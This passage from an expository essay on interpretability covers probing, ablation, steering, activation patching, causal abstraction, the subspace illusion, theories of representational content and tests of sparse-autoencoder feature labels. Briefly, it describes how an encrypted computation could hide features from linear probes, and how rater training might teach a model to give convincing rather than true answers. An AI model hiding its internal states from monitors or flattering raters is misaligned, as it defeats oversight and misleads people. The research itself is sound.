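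The gap arises partly because networks learn easy features first, and training the network on the hard feature first narrowed it. The rest arises because a network can compute a nonlinear feature in several ways, each with its own intermediate steps. When the researchers also counted the variance due to every pattern of the four relevant inputs, the gap disappeared in the networks that had learned the hard feature first. Rare features took smaller shares of the variance than common ones of equal difficulty. The bias towards easy features isn't universal, since in some image networks shape took a larger share than colour, although colour was easier to learn.

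These shares matter because many methods treat variance as a sign of importance. Principal component analysis keeps the directions of greatest variance. Two directions preserved the easy feature perfectly, but accuracy on the hard one stayed at chance until the researchers kept at least four. Sparse autoencoders may have a similar bias, because their training penalises squared reconstruction error. Looking at single neurons can also mislead, since most neurons that carried information about the hard feature responded more strongly to the easy one. Lampinen and colleagues warn of a "streetlight effect", in which researchers study the features that are easiest to detect and overlook others that matter to behaviour.

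A feature's share of the variance depends on how the network is built, and changes that preserve the network's function can alter it. For example, the tenfold rescaling of a ReLU neuron in the previous section cuts the neuron's variance a hundredfold. So a small share of the variance, such as 5%, is a poor reason to call a feature unimportant.

The 2025 paper adds a more extreme case, homomorphic encryption, which is a way of doing calculations on encrypted data without decrypting it. Every step produces an encrypted result, and anyone with the key can decrypt it to get what the ordinary calculation would have given at that step. A network that worked this way could compute with a feature at every layer. A decoder with the key would recover the feature perfectly, but linear probes and other simple decoders would fail to detect it.

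Choosing a probe about as powerful as the network's next layer isn't enough to avoid this problem. The rationale for such a probe is that a layer can use only what it can read, but each layer of the encrypted network could perform simple operations on the encrypted values without ever reading the feature in a form that a probe would detect.

Trained networks are unlikely to work this way. Lampinen and colleagues note that homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical uses, and suggest that similar limits may lead brains and trained networks to use simpler formats. This is a reason to expect simple probes to find many of the features a network uses, but it rests on an assumption about how networks learn, and a failed probe can't confirm that assumption.

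## Testing whether the network uses the information

A successful probe shows that information is in the activations, but later layers may not use it. To find out whether they do, researchers need interventions. Joshi and colleagues place both methods on Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions, where evidence from one rung doesn't settle questions on the rung above. Probes address the lowest rung, which is about whether two things go together. Interventions address the middle rung, which is about whether changing one thing changes another, usually on average over a set of prompts. The top rung concerns single cases, such as what change to a model's activations would have made it refuse a particular prompt that tricked it into giving harmful help.

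### Ablation, steering and swapping

In an ablation, researchers remove a part's contribution, for instance by setting its activation to zero. If the network then fails at a task, its performance depended on that part under the conditions tested. The failure doesn't show what the part represents. Cutting a computer's power stops every program on it, but the power supply doesn't represent anything in those programs. An ablation can also miss a part that matters, because backup components that are inactive in normal runs can take over, as McGrath and colleagues found in 2023.

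In steering, researchers set the activations along a direction to a chosen value, as Templeton and colleagues did when they clamped the bridge latent. This supports the claim that the direction can influence the output in a certain way, but it doesn't show that the direction carries the property named in the claim. Network C from the section on changing the weights computes a + 2b in a single hidden unit, h. Raising h by 1 raises the output by 1, as would raising a by 1 or b by a half. A researcher could present this as a perfect demonstration of steering a, although C has no separate place for a.

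Researchers can also swap in activations from another input, a method called activation patching or an interchange intervention. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives a simple example. Researchers run a language model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save one component's activations. They then run the model on "The Colosseum is in", but replace that component's activations with the saved ones. If the model now continues with "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component probably helps to recall where landmarks are. Unlike steering, swapping a whole component's activations uses only values that the component takes on real inputs.

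Swapping h between runs shows that h in network C does not carry a alone. Suppose the first input has a = 1 and b = 1, which gives an output of 3, and the second has a = 2 and b = 5, which gives 12. If h carried only a, moving it from the second run into the first would give 2 + 2 × 1 = 4, but it gives 12. Network A has a separate unit for a, and swapping that unit gives 4. Network B stores a + b and a − b, and swapping either unit gives the wrong answer. Swapping only the part of its hidden vector along the direction (1, 1) changes (2, 0) to (3, 1), and the output is 1.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 4.

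If b had been 1 in both runs, C would have passed the test too. A swap is therefore good evidence about one property only if the two inputs also differ in the other properties that the part might carry.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

The expected answer of 4 came from a small algorithm that stores a and b separately and then computes a + 2b. Causal abstraction extends this kind of test to whole algorithms. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) treat both the network and the algorithm as causal models, in which a rule computes each variable from others. An intervention overrides a rule, for instance by fixing a variable at 1.

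An alignment gives each variable of the algorithm its own group of units in the network, and a way to translate that group's activations into the variable's value. It can leave some units out. The algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network if, for every intervention that the alignment covers,

translation of (the network's state after the intervention) = the algorithm's state after the matching intervention.

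Their example is a task that psychologists have given to children and animals. The input consists of two pairs of objects, and the task is to tell whether the relation within the first pair, same or different, is also the relation within the second. An obvious algorithm sets S₁ to 1 if the first pair match, sets S₂ to 1 if the second pair match, and answers "same" if S₁ = S₂. Geiger and colleagues built a network by hand that follows this algorithm for inputs x₁ to x₄:

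h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

k₁ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄), k₂ = ReLU(h₃ + h₄ − h₁ − h₂), k₃ = h₁ + h₂, k₄ = h₃ + h₄

y = ReLU(k₁ + k₂ − 0.99k₃ − 0.99k₄)

An output of 0 means "same" and a positive output means "different". Geiger and colleagues print the last two weights as +0.99, but with those weights the network would get (1, 0, 1, 0) wrong. The minus signs used here match the formula in *Causal Abstraction* (2023), which contains the larger network that they simplified.

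The alignment assigns h₁ and h₂ to S₁ and translates them as 1 if they are equal and 0 if they aren't. It assigns h₃ and h₄ to S₂ in the same way, and leaves out the k units. The table shows the network running on the input (1, 0, 1, 1), then on (1, 1, 0, 1), and then on the first input again with the values of h₃ and h₄ taken from the second run.

| Run | h₁ to h₄ | k₁ to k₄ | y | Network's answer | S₁, S₂ |
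|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1, 1) | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | different | 0, 1 |
| (1, 1, 0, 1) | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 | different | 1, 0 |
| (1, 0, 1, 1) with h₃ and h₄ swapped in | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | same | 0, 0 |

Both ordinary runs give "different", but the swap gives "same". The algorithm predicts this, because the swap changes S₂ from 1 to 0 and leaves S₁ at 0. The swap can't have just carried over the second run's answer, since that answer was "different".

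Interchange accuracy is the share of swaps on which a network and an algorithm give the same answer. Here it is 100% for inputs of 0s and 1s, because h₁ + h₂ and h₃ + h₄ are each still 0 or 1 after any swap, and the network is right in all four cases.

The algorithm and the network can disagree when activations take values that no input produces. Suppose someone runs the network on (1, 0, 1, 1) and steers h₄ to 0.001. Then h₃ and h₄ differ, so S₂ counts as 0 and the algorithm gives "same", but the network's output is about 0.008, which means "different". Perfect interchange accuracy therefore supports a claim about the states the network reaches on real inputs, but not about every value its activations could be set to.

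### Recoding the activations first

Training seldom gives each variable its own neurons. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), Geiger and colleagues trained a three-layer network on the same-or-different task, with random vectors as the objects. They found no groups of neurons that matched the algorithm's variables, but they did find a match after rotating the hidden layer, much as *a* can be recovered from network B only along a diagonal direction.

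They found the rotation with distributed alignment search. This method rotates the activations from two runs, swaps a few of the rotated coordinates, reverses the rotation and runs the rest of the network. Training adjusts only the rotation until the network's outputs match the algorithm's outputs after the corresponding swap.

Geiger and colleagues define implementation using translations, which are reversible recodings of a network's variables. A network implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of some permitted translation of the network. The definition doesn't specify which translations are permitted, and that choice can determine whether a network counts as implementing a given algorithm.

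They show this with a circuit that takes a shortcut. One of its gates computes S₁, but nothing uses its output. Another gate takes all four inputs and computes the final answer, D, in one step, and the output copies D. No gate computes S₂. But S₂ is 1 exactly when S₁ and D are equal, so we can recode the pair (S₁, D) as (S₁, S₂) without losing information. After this recoding, the shortcut circuit counts as implementing the algorithm.

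But the interventions become odd. Setting S₁ to 0 requires fixing the unread gate at 0 and also rewriting the rule for D, so that D ignores the first pair and is 1 when the members of the second pair differ. Swapping the S₁ gate alone doesn't change the answer. Geiger and colleagues recognise that many people would deny that this circuit really follows the algorithm.

### The theorem that any algorithm fits

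In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under five assumptions, the definition becomes empty if every translation is permitted. For any network that solves a task and any algorithm for the same task, some reversible recoding of each layer's activations, which they call an alignment map, makes the algorithm correctly predict the result of every swap.

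- The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This holds for finite texts and for digital images of a fixed size.
- In every layer, different inputs produce different activations. Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem makes this a safe assumption for transformers. Network C violates it when a and b can be any numbers.
- From every layer, the network can still reach every possible answer. For each answer, there are some activations that would produce it without a tie. A language model with too few dimensions for its vocabulary might violate this.
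- The network is large enough for the algorithm to fit. Each of the algorithm's variables can have its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron left over in each layer.
- The network gives the correct answer on every input.

The proof builds the map layer by layer. Real inputs produce only countably many activation vectors, while the space they lie in has uncountably many points, which leaves room to recode them. Sutter and colleagues choose a recoding in which each coordinate alone identifies the whole history of the run. Any coordinate can then represent any variable, because a lookup table can give the variable's value for each history.

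A swap combines coordinates from different runs, sometimes into a combination that no ordinary run produces. The map can send such a combination back to any unused activation vector, and Sutter and colleagues choose one that makes the network give the answer the algorithm requires. The third assumption guarantees that such vectors exist, and because networks are continuous, there are enough of them that none has to be used twice.

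So after such a swap, the map determines the right answer and puts the network into a state that will produce it. In the hand-built network, by contrast, the swap gave h₁ to h₄ the values 1, 0, 0 and 1, which are the network's own activations on the input (1, 0, 0, 1).

Putnam in 1988 and Searle in 1992 had already argued that, on a naive definition of implementation, almost any physical object implements almost any computation, because one can always label the object's successive states to match the computation. Chalmers and others replied that a computation has parts, and that the object must have matching parts with matching causal relations. Geiger and colleagues see the new theorem as a stronger version of Putnam and Searle's argument, because the same result holds even when matching parts and causal relations are required.

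### Aligning algorithms with untrained networks

The theorem shows only that a map exists. Sutter and colleagues also tested whether ordinary training can find one. They compared three kinds of map: one that uses the neurons as they are, a linear one like the rotation above, and a reversible neural network, which can be highly nonlinear.

They first trained a small network on the same-or-different task, and it got over 99% of answers right. With linear maps, the interchange accuracy of the expected algorithm fell sharply in the third layer, but with nonlinear maps it was close to perfect in every layer. The apparent location of S₁ and S₂ therefore depended on the kind of map, so the drop with linear maps does not show that the network compares the pairs early and then discards the results.

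The most powerful map also reached over 80% on an untrained network with random weights. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because an untrained network doesn't solve the task.

For one algorithm, interchange accuracy stayed near 50%, about chance, with every kind of map. This algorithm copies the first object into a variable and then computes the answer from that variable and the other three objects. The result doesn't contradict the theorem, because a map can exist even if training can't find it. Further tests suggested that the hidden layers did contain the first object's identity and that the reversible network was too small to use it. A low interchange accuracy can therefore mean either that the network doesn't work as the algorithm does or that the search for a map failed.

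The second set of experiments used Pythia, a family of language models with checkpoints saved throughout training. The models had to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to", where the right name is the one that hasn't been repeated. The algorithm has one internal variable, recording whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. With a nonlinear map, the algorithm matched untrained models of every size perfectly. It could also be fitted, less accurately, to trained models with 31 and 70 million parameters, which can't do the task.

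The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task only around training step 3,000. An eight-layer map gave nearly perfect interchange accuracy before, during and after that. Smaller nonlinear maps reached perfect accuracy later in training, and linear maps came close only at the end, improving roughly as the model's own performance did.

Alignment maps, like probes, should be compared against an untrained baseline. By this standard, the eight-layer map gives no evidence that Pythia uses the order of the names, while the linear map gives some. But the linear map's evidence is open to doubt, because its interchange accuracy was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy on the task. Sutter and colleagues take this as a sign that a linear map may also learn part of the task.

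### Allowing only linear maps

The theorem's proof needs highly nonlinear maps, so one reply is to forbid them. Most researchers already avoid them. For example, *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), a study of how the language model Llama reasons about cyclic concepts, and *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026), on how to diagnose and improve alignments, both use distributed alignment search to look for linear subspaces. This choice makes sense because layers begin by multiplying the activations by weights, so they can easily pick up information that lies along a direction.

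But this restriction adds a structural assumption to the functional claim. Saying that the network implements this algorithm now also means that it stores the algorithm's variables in a linear format. If an engineer recoded a hidden layer nonlinearly and had the next layer reverse the recoding before doing anything else, the outputs and each variable's causes and effects would stay the same, but the claim could become false.

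Whether neural networks encode features linearly is an empirical question. Csordás and colleagues (2024) trained small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, to repeat lists of symbols. The networks stored a symbol's identity in a vector's direction and its place in the list in the vector's length, so vectors with the same direction but different lengths could represent the same symbol at different places. Geiger and colleagues know of no such case in a large pretrained language model. Sutter and colleagues think there is strong evidence for nonlinear encoding in neural networks more widely, and cite work that found days of the week arranged in a circle. Geiger and colleagues count the circle as a linear feature with more than one dimension, so part of the disagreement is about what "linear" means.

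*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) uses another restriction, which is that each concept must have its own block of coordinates, and intervening on the block must correspond to intervening on the concept. This restriction alone wouldn't exclude Sutter and colleagues' maps, because they also give each variable its own coordinate. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that several alignment maps can exist between one network and one algorithm. A successful map is therefore weak evidence that its directions are special.

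### The subspace illusion

Linear maps can also mislead, as Makelov and colleagues found. To swap along a single direction v of length one, researchers measure how far the activations from each run lie along v, and add the difference:

new activations = old activations + (p′ − p)v

Here p is the reading along v in the current run and p′ is the reading in the other run. For this to change the output, the reading along v must differ between the two inputs, and v must affect later layers. But v can get these two properties from two unrelated directions. One, which Makelov and colleagues call disconnected, varies with the input but doesn't affect later layers. The other, which they call dormant, would affect the output but doesn't vary in normal runs.

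For example, suppose a network has three hidden units, which take the values x, 0 and x on an input x, and its output weights are 0, 2 and 1. The output is 0 × x + 2 × 0 + 1 × x = x, so only the third unit contributes. Suppose we then take a run with x = 1 and replace its component along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which leaves out the third unit, with the component from a run with x = 5. The hidden vector changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This matches the output for x = 5, so the swap appears to succeed completely, but it worked by activating the second unit, which is always 0 in an ordinary run.

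Ablating the direction doesn't reveal the problem. If we remove everything along (1, 1, 0)/√2 from the activations (5, 0, 5), we get (2.5, −2.5, 5), and the output falls from 5 to 0, so the direction seems necessary as well as sufficient. Setting each of the first two units to zero separately would show that neither contributes to the output.

Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2, on the task of choosing between two names. Distributed alignment search produced a direction inside one feed-forward layer that seemed to encode the names' positions, but earlier work had shown that this layer contributes almost nothing to the task. They also found a direction for position in the residual stream, but this one held up in further experiments on the mechanism. In addition, they showed that a swap along one direction is roughly equivalent to a simple edit of the weights, which could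 explain why researchers can sometimes change a fact by editing a layer that doesn't store it.

Researchers can test for the illusion by splitting a direction into the part that the next layer's weights read and the part they don't, then repeating the swap with only the first part. If the effect mostly disappears, the researchers call the original direction illusory.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that this test also rejects good explanations. In the network with three units, the obviously correct direction is (0, 0, 1), the third unit. The part of it that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping with this part moves the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so the correct direction counts as illusory. The same calculation for the misleading direction moves the output further, to 2.6.

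Wu and colleagues add that the original code rescales the part that is read to length one, which they expect to make the problem worse. In this example rescaling makes the problem milder, because the swap then gives 5 for both directions. So with a single output, the test ranks the two directions the wrong way round without rescaling and can't tell them apart with it. A real feed-forward layer has hundreds of outputs, so the example doesn't show that the test is useless there.

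Wu and colleagues' objection to the GPT-2 result is stronger. Interchange accuracy in the feed-forward layers was between 0% and 4.2%, while the model got 91.6% of the names right. Makelov and colleagues had instead measured how much the gap between the model's scores for the two names changed. Wu and colleagues considered 4% accuracy a failure to find anything. They had reached about 85% when studying how another model, Alpaca, solved a simple reasoning task.

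They also reject the word "illusion", because they think networks do contain such directions and that discovering them is useful. The network with three units computes something like x − x + x, so it copies its input in two ways at once, and the linear algebra gives no reason to prefer either description. Makelov and colleagues had considered a similar reading, in which two directions both carry the information and normally cancel each other out, but thought it implausible that nearly every feed-forward layer between two communicating parts of a network would contain such a pair.

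For feature claims, the answer depends on what "uses" means. Both directions in the small network count as used if swapping along a direction only has to change the output as predicted. If the information must also normally travel along that direction, only the third unit counts. But we can say that the swap opened a new route only if we treat the second and third units as separate parts, and the output depends only on their weighted sum, which is 5 after either swap.

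This verdict therefore also depends on the assumption that single units are real parts of the network's structure. As with claims about single neurons, this assumption is more reasonable inside feed-forward layers than in the residual stream. Researchers who find a direction inside a feed-forward layer should at least check whether the activations of the neurons that produce its effect ever vary on real inputs.

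### Requiring predictions about new cases

Geiger and colleagues reply to the theorem differently. They allow every translation and accept that, in a minimal sense, a network implements every algorithm that fits. Implementation in this sense still guarantees that one could in principle control the network in all the ways the algorithm describes. But they deny that an algorithm explains what a network does just because the network implements it. A good explanation should also predict behaviour nobody has yet observed, including behaviour after further training.

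Suppose a child passes the same-or-different test with pairs of shapes and pairs of faces. If she follows the algorithm with S₁ and S₂, she should also pass with pairs of arrows that point up or down, as long as she can tell the arrows apart. If she fails, whatever serves as S₂ in her mind represents sameness for only some kinds of things, if at all.

Sutter and colleagues' maps do badly by this standard. When they trained a map on some names and tested it on others, interchange accuracy was low. They describe the map they construct in their proof as extreme overfitting, because building it requires complete knowledge of the network's activations. Someone who already knew how the network behaves on every input wouldn't need an explanation to predict its behavior.

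There is also evidence that internal variables with a causal role help predict a model's behavior. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether a language model would answer correctly in tasks that involved manipulating symbols, recalling facts and following instructions. One of their methods checks whether the model has computed the key variables of a known algorithm, and the other predicts from the values of those variables. Both worked well on familiar kinds of input, and on unfamiliar kinds they did better than methods that used internal features without regard to their causal role.

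In principle, the requirement to predict new cases assumes nothing about how a network stores information. In practice, Huang and colleagues made a structural assumption by searching only for linear variables. Geiger and colleagues also expect predictions to extend to new inputs only if the algorithm's variables are "native to how the system works". The assumption of linearity can be tested, however. If linear variables stopped predicting well and nonlinear ones did better, researchers would have a reason to change the kind of map they allow.

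Correctly predicting a network's answers to new inputs isn't always enough to show that it uses S₂. If the arrows reach the shortcut circuit as 0s and 1s, it gives the same answer to every input as a circuit that computes S₁ and S₂ separately. The two circuits behave differently when someone damages or swaps a single gate, and they may also do so after further training. A prediction can support the claim that a network uses S₂ only if networks without S₂ would behave differently in the case predicted.

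## Deciding what a feature represents and when it is wrong

Interventions can show what causes an internal state and what the state causes, but not what it represents. Suppose one part of an image classifier is active on most photographs of cats and makes the network answer "cat". That part might represent cats or cat-shaped things. Philosophers call an account of what determines this a theory of content. The table shows how our verdict on the same behaviour would depend on which of three possible contents the part has.

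| Photograph | The part is | If it represents cats | If it represents cat-shaped things | If it represents whatever activates it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a cat sitting up | active | right | right | right |
| a china cat | active | wrong | right | right |
| a cat curled into a ball | inactive | wrong | right | right |

The part's causes and effects are the same in all three columns. In the last column it can never be wrong, so calling it a representation adds nothing to saying that certain things activate it. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, give the example of a state in a frog's brain that occurs usually in response to flies but sometimes in response to bees. On a simple causal theory, this state represents "fly or bee", so it is correct in response to either insect.

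In a language model, a state might also represent the word "cat" rather than the animal, because the model may receive only text. Activity on "cat burglar" is an error if the state represents cats, but not if it represents the word.

### Harding's three criteria

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property:

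- **Information:** the activations carry information about the property.
- **Use:** the system uses that information to perform a task.
- **Misrepresentation:** the activations for a particular input could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

Harding turns each criterion into a test. If a probe can predict the property from the activations on new inputs, the activations carry information about it. To test whether the system uses that information, researchers change the activations so that probes become less certain about the property but make the same predictions about other properties. Nobody knows exactly how the later layers read the information, so the change should affect every successful probe that is a plausible stand-in for those layers. If the system uses the information, its output should then get worse in a way that fits the property.

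For example, a model that has read "the man with the children" might give "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If it uses the fact that the subject is singular, removing that information should move both probabilities towards 50%. A change to 99% for "was" and 1% for "were" might also make the predictions worse, but it wouldn't show that the model used whether the subject was singular or plural.

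Harding illustrates misrepresentation with an imagined case in which the language model BERT wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. A researcher suspects that the model treats "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, the researcher would change the activations until the probes classified the word as a noun, again leaving other properties unchanged. If the model then became more likely to accept the sentence, that would be evidence that the original activations misrepresented the word.

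This test requires the researcher to know the right label for "waltzes" and which output is better, and the researcher can't learn either from the network's causal workings. When BERT rejects the sentence, its activations have causes and effects just as they do when it accepts one, and none of these shows that the rejection is a mistake.

The information a feature carries can't determine when it is wrong either. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that on the philosopher Fred Dretske's account, a state can carry the information that something is true only if it is true. A state therefore can't carry false information. Statistical measures, such as a probe's accuracy, allow for errors but don't determine which cases are errors. A probe that is 98% accurate for cats might be 100% accurate for "cats or china cats".

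Harding avoids this problem by stipulating the task and a measure of how good each output is. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that tying representation to a task makes claims about representation less general, and so less useful in explanations. It also leaves misrepresentation out of its own criteria, on the grounds that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything alone. That may be a good reason not to require a test for misrepresentation, but we still need to distinguish correct from incorrect states to say that a feature represents cats and not whatever activates it.

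### Causal role in a larger system

Cummins proposed in 1975 that a part's function is its contribution to some capacity of the system that contains it. On this view, even making a thumping noise could count as the heart's function, if we want to explain how doctors diagnose heart disease by listening.

On this account, a functional claim describes a causal role, and a structural claim only identifies the part that has it. The capacity the researcher chooses to explain sets the standard of correctness. For example, a feature's activity on a photograph of a china cat is an error if the capacity is sorting photographs by animal, but not if it is sorting them by shape. Harding's stipulated task sets the standard in much the same way.

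The main objection is that what a state represents then depends on the researcher's interests, so two researchers could assign it different contents without either being wrong. This matters less when the choice has a practical basis. A company that wants to detect fraud has a reason to count activity on honest transactions as false alarms, but these are errors in the company's use of the feature and don't show that the network has misrepresented anything.

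### What training shaped the part to do

Larry Wright proposed in 1973 that a part's function is the effect that explains why the part is there. Nicholas Shea developed a related account of representation. He argued in 2007 that a history of selection isn't enough for a state to represent something, because the state must also carry information about it. In a 2018 book, he bases the standard of success on outcomes that some process has stabilised.

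Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, lists Shea's three processes: natural selection, contribution to an individual's survival, and learning from feedback. A frog snaps at small black flying things, but it keeps this habit because most have been flies, or at least nutritious. Catching something inedible is therefore an error, even if it is small, black and flying.

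On this account, "function" means purpose, and what a feature represents depends partly on its history. Suppose chance produced a network with exactly the same weights as a trained one. The two would have the same structure and causal roles, and would produce the same outputs from the same inputs, but the accidental network's states would have no purpose and so could not misrepresent anything. No probe or intervention could distinguish the two networks, so the evidence would have to come from their histories, such as the training data and the measure of error.

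*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) applies the idea to the Golden Gate Bridge feature. If the feature's function is to represent the bridge, activating it for something else is an error. The steered model would then be misapplying the concept when it claims to be the bridge, even though researchers caused the error by clamping the latent.

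### Whether gradient descent counts as selection

Beckmann and Queloz report an argument by Mollo and Millière that training is a form of selection and so gives internal states their functions. One objection is that natural selection works on a population of variants, some of which leave more descendants, whereas gradient descent adjusts the weights of a single network. Harding notes that populations of models also undergo selection, since the less successful ones fall out of use, but this selects whole models and can't easily explain why one of them has a particular feature.

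Shea's account doesn't require a population, because learning from feedback is enough. Nor does Wright's proposal, on which a part's effects must explain its presence. In gradient descent, they can. The basic update is

new weight = old weight − step size × (change in error per unit change in the weight)

so each adjustment depends on how the weight affects the error. This seems close enough to selection for the purposes of a theory of content. But it doesn't give every part of a trained network a function. A weight that never affects the error may keep its random starting value, and a pattern may persist only as a side effect of something useful. To argue that a feature has a function, researchers need evidence that it helped to lower the error during training, for instance from removing it in saved checkpoints.

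A more serious problem is that training may not favour one content over another. If every cat-shaped thing in the training photographs was a cat, detecting cats and detecting cat-shaped things would have lowered the training loss equally. Training would then give us no reason to call the network's response to a china cat a mistake.

People also disagree about which task a model is trained to do. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but few people hear about it and nobody retrains a model that answers "Warsaw". The model now fails if its task is to give the true answer, but it still succeeds if its task is to predict the most likely next word, because most people still write "Warsaw".

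Williams argues that next-word prediction alone trains a network to predict what the text says, even when the text is false. Later training on human ratings can teach it to give true answers, because raters reward answers partly for being true. Millière and Buckner report a similar argument by Mollo and Millière. However, raters can reward only what they believe to be true, so this training might instead teach the network to give answers that raters find convincing. Those answers differ from true ones wherever raters make consistent mistakes.

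### Map-like resemblance

A map represents a country partly because distances on the paper correspond to distances on the ground. Williams examines whether language models could represent the world in a similar way, through a "structural" match between relations among their internal states and relations among things in the world. In one of Williams's examples, Abdou and colleagues (2021) found that similarities between a model's activations for colour words modestly matched similarities between the colours themselves.

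Resemblance seems to provide a standard of correctness, since a map that puts Warsaw south of Kraków is wrong. But Williams stresses that resemblance is too common to be enough for representation. Distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might happen to match distances between asteroids in another galaxy without representing them. Williams therefore also requires that later processing be sensitive to the relations among the internal states, and that the system's success depend on how well those relations match the ones in the world.

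There is some evidence that models meet the first condition. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) took a vector that a model added when it turned "Poland" into "Warsaw". Adding the same vector in other runs could turn "China" into "Beijing" and "Somalia" into "Mogadishu". The intervention had no effect in 37% of cases, so adding this vector is at most part of how the model finds capitals.

The second condition is harder to test, because patterns in text also resemble the world. A model's activations might match the relations between colours only because they match how people use colour words. Williams suggests changing the activations to fit either the world or the word statistics more closely, and seeing which change improves performance more. The world and the word statistics should sometimes differ, since "Australia" probably appears more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", its capital.

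Chen and colleagues (2023) did part of this experiment. They used probes to find directions for latitude and longitude, then pushed the activations for city names away from the correct coordinates. The models became much worse at naming the country each city was in. Pushing towards the correct coordinates helped only slightly. Williams points out that they didn't test the rival explanation from word statistics. They also scored answers by whether they were true, although the models had been trained only to predict text.

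On this account, a claim about content is both structural and functional, because the geometry determines which resemblances exist and the system's use of them determines which ones matter. Braun and colleagues arranged a hidden layer in the shape of an elephant without changing the network's outputs, so the input-output function doesn't guarantee a map-like representation. The account still needs a history as well as resemblance, because Williams takes the standard of success from training.

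### Freiesleben's definition of representing a concept

*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023), a preprint by Timo Freiesleben, starts from the roles people agree concepts play, which avoids the dispute about what concepts are. Under the definition in Freiesleben's 2026 version, which Ronge and colleagues use, part of a model represents a concept if it is active when the input contains instances of the concept, and if manipulating it changes the concept's role in the model's prediction. For instance, a part represents addition if it is active whenever the network adds, and if removing it leaves the network unable to solve addition problems it could solve before.

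The definition has a structural half, a claim about activations, and a functional half, a claim about causal role. Both halves concern the finished network, so the definition is easier to test than the accounts based on history. But it lacks a standard of correctness. Taken literally, it also implies that a part that is always active represents addition if the network can't add without it, which is the same problem as with the computer's power supply.

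Ronge and colleagues found a latent that an automatic system had labelled as concerning climate change, but it was active on 96.67% of tokens. It would be active when almost any concept was present, and so would pass the first half of the definition for almost any concept. Researchers therefore also need to require that the part be mostly inactive when the concept is absent, and to say what makes the remaining activity an error.

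### Coffee features that respond to coffins

Ronge and colleagues tested how well labels match latents in Llama 3.1, using one autoencoder for each of the model's 32 layers. Each had about 32,000 latents, which another language model had labelled from texts that activated them. The researchers compared selected labels with the latents' activity on new texts and with the effects of steering.

Some labels proved accurate when tested. A latent in layer 18 labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms" was active on coffee words in English, German and Japanese. Increasing its activation made the model complete "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita.

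Other labels were too broad or too narrow. A latent labelled "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences" also responded to exposure in photography. One labelled "Morocco" responded to the letters "mor", including in "morsel". One labelled as representing drinks, "particularly wine and coffee", responded after "cup of" even when the next word was "poison", but not to "coffee" on its own.

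The team also compared five coffee latents from layer 18, whose labels ranged from café culture to coffee's cultural significance. They chose a list of ten terms to fit each label and measured every latent's activity on every list. After rescaling, only two of the five lists activated their intended latent more than the other four. So although all five latents concerned coffee, the labels distinguished them poorly. These are selected examples, so they show that labels can fail but not how often.

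The latent from the first section that responded to both "coffee" and "coffin" is a useful test of the theories. If it represented coffee, its response to "coffin" would be a mistake. We would then expect its activity to make the model mention coffee in text about funerals, and suppressing it to improve the text. But suppressing it only made the model avoid a suitable word, so nothing suggests that the model had confused coffins with coffee.

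The training account also suggests that the label was wrong and the latent's response to "coffin" is correct, since recognising the letters "coff" helps a model predict the rest of either word.

### "Reasoning" features set off by inserted words

In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested a more ambitious label, "reasoning feature". Researchers often look for such features by comparing a model's activations on step-by-step solutions with those on ordinary text. But the solutions contain more words such as "wait" and "let", so a latent could distinguish the two kinds of text without tracking reasoning.

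The team studied 22 combinations of model, layer and reasoning dataset. For each, they selected the 100 latents with the largest standardised difference in activity between the two kinds of text. They then inserted a few of the words or short phrases that most activated each latent into ordinary text. Between 45% and 90% of the latents became significantly more active. These figures include latents whose average activity rose by as little as 0.2 standard deviations, but many of the increases were large.

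Next, they examined 248 latents that had passed this test. Another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, guessed what each latent responded to and wrote two kinds of counterexample:

- text without reasoning that raised the latent above half its highest activation on the original reasoning samples;
- paraphrases that kept the reasoning but brought the latent below 5% of that maximum.

Gemini had up to ten rounds to find three of each. It classified none of the 248 latents as a genuine reasoning feature, and it classified 236 of them with high confidence as tracking something else. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or formal phrases such as "We are given".

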